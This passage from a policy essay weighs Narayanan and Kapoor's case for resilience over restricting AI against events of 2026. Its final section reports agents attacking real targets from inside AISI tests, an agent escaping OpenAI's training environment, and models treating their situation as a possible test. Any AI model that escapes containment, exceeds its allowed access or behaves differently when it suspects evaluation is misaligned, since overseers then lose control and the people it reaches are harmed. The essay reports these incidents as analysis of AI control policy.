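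The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An earlier summit in September had led the United States to announce a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These may be more useful because officials can use them when something goes wrong.

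These statements endorse human control but do not define it, so a drone operator who approves a target every ten seconds counts as "involved" in each decision. They also include no inspections or penalties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft contains many pages of rules on chips and inspections because it assumes that the two countries do not trust each other.

### The case for resilience before restriction

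The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many of these restrictions would be a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

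They argue first that AI will spread slowly. A better AI method changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around the product, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to spot patients nobody has diagnosed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators reinforce their caution.

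Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they care more about power, meaning the ability to change the world. They think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring much power. If so, safety would not depend on giving the system good aims.

They also say that engineers have many methods between reviewing every action and trusting the machine, such as audits, automatic circuit breakers, reversible actions, and giving each program only the access it needs. If a system requires approval for everything, they say, reviewers will approve actions without checking them or the system will lose to a less safe competitor, which is close to Branwen's view. They would combine confinement with human control, as in a nuclear reactor, where a tightly limited automatic tool does the jobs that require superhuman speed and people control the whole plant.

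Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competing American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies all neglected safety to save money until regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason. They concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their optimism does not extend to the drones in Branwen's example.

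Their case against restriction is mainly about what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing models' parameters. They make several objections:

- Many organisations already know how to build capable models. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce a limit.
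- If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw affects everybody. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.
- Defenders lose access to good tools, while determined attackers can train their own.
- Only the licensed companies' researchers could study the most capable models closely, so fewer people would find their faults.
- Power would be concentrated in those companies and the governments that supervise them.

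They would put the main defences where an attack takes effect. A model helping to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. Similarly, suppliers can screen orders for materials used in biological weapons.

Because experts disagree deeply, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. They do not trust calculations based on the probability of a catastrophe, since there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate it. That objection applies to any break-even formula for choosing between oversight and confinement. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unpredictable events. Most of their proposals should be useful in any future. These include reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers,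 early warning systems and more technical experts in government.

Other measures would help only if AI is a normal technology, and could make a superintelligence harder to control. The main example is encouraging competition by letting companies publish their models. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

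### How the argument looks after 2026

Some of what happened in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Programmers who adopted AI tools wrote far more code, but their releases rose much less. In July, AISI noticed unusual network traffic and so caught the agents that had attacked real targets during its tests. Watching for such traffic is the kind of ordinary defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

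But the same incident is a problem for their claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. Nobody had deployed those agents, yet they reached real people and organisations from inside a test. In September another agent escaped from OpenAI's training environment. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies gives no protection before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to discover that a system is dangerous while it does less important work, before they trust it with more, but this is less reassuring when a model often treats its situation as a possible test.

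Caution did not reliably slow adoption either. The software company that He and colleagues studied let more changes bypass human review as its output grew. It saw no increase in the changes it had to undo, so it had little reason to restore the reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that businesses will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Market pressure can correct faults that show up quickly, but it may not correct a hidden security hole, which can cost nothing for years before becoming expensive.

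The plan to change course later is the hardest part to reconcile with conditions in 2026. A government cannot recall a model once a company has published its parameters. It also cannot meter chips built without meters, and replacing the world's stock would take years. Keeping restriction possible in case it becomes necessary would mean putting security features into new chips now, before the need is apparent, and being slow to publish the most capable models.

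Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments rarely leave such powers unused. A regulator that can switch off any large model could use that power against a critic or a competitor. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies, perhaps in different countries, to approve each shutdown, but getting every approval may take too long to stop a dangerous model in time.
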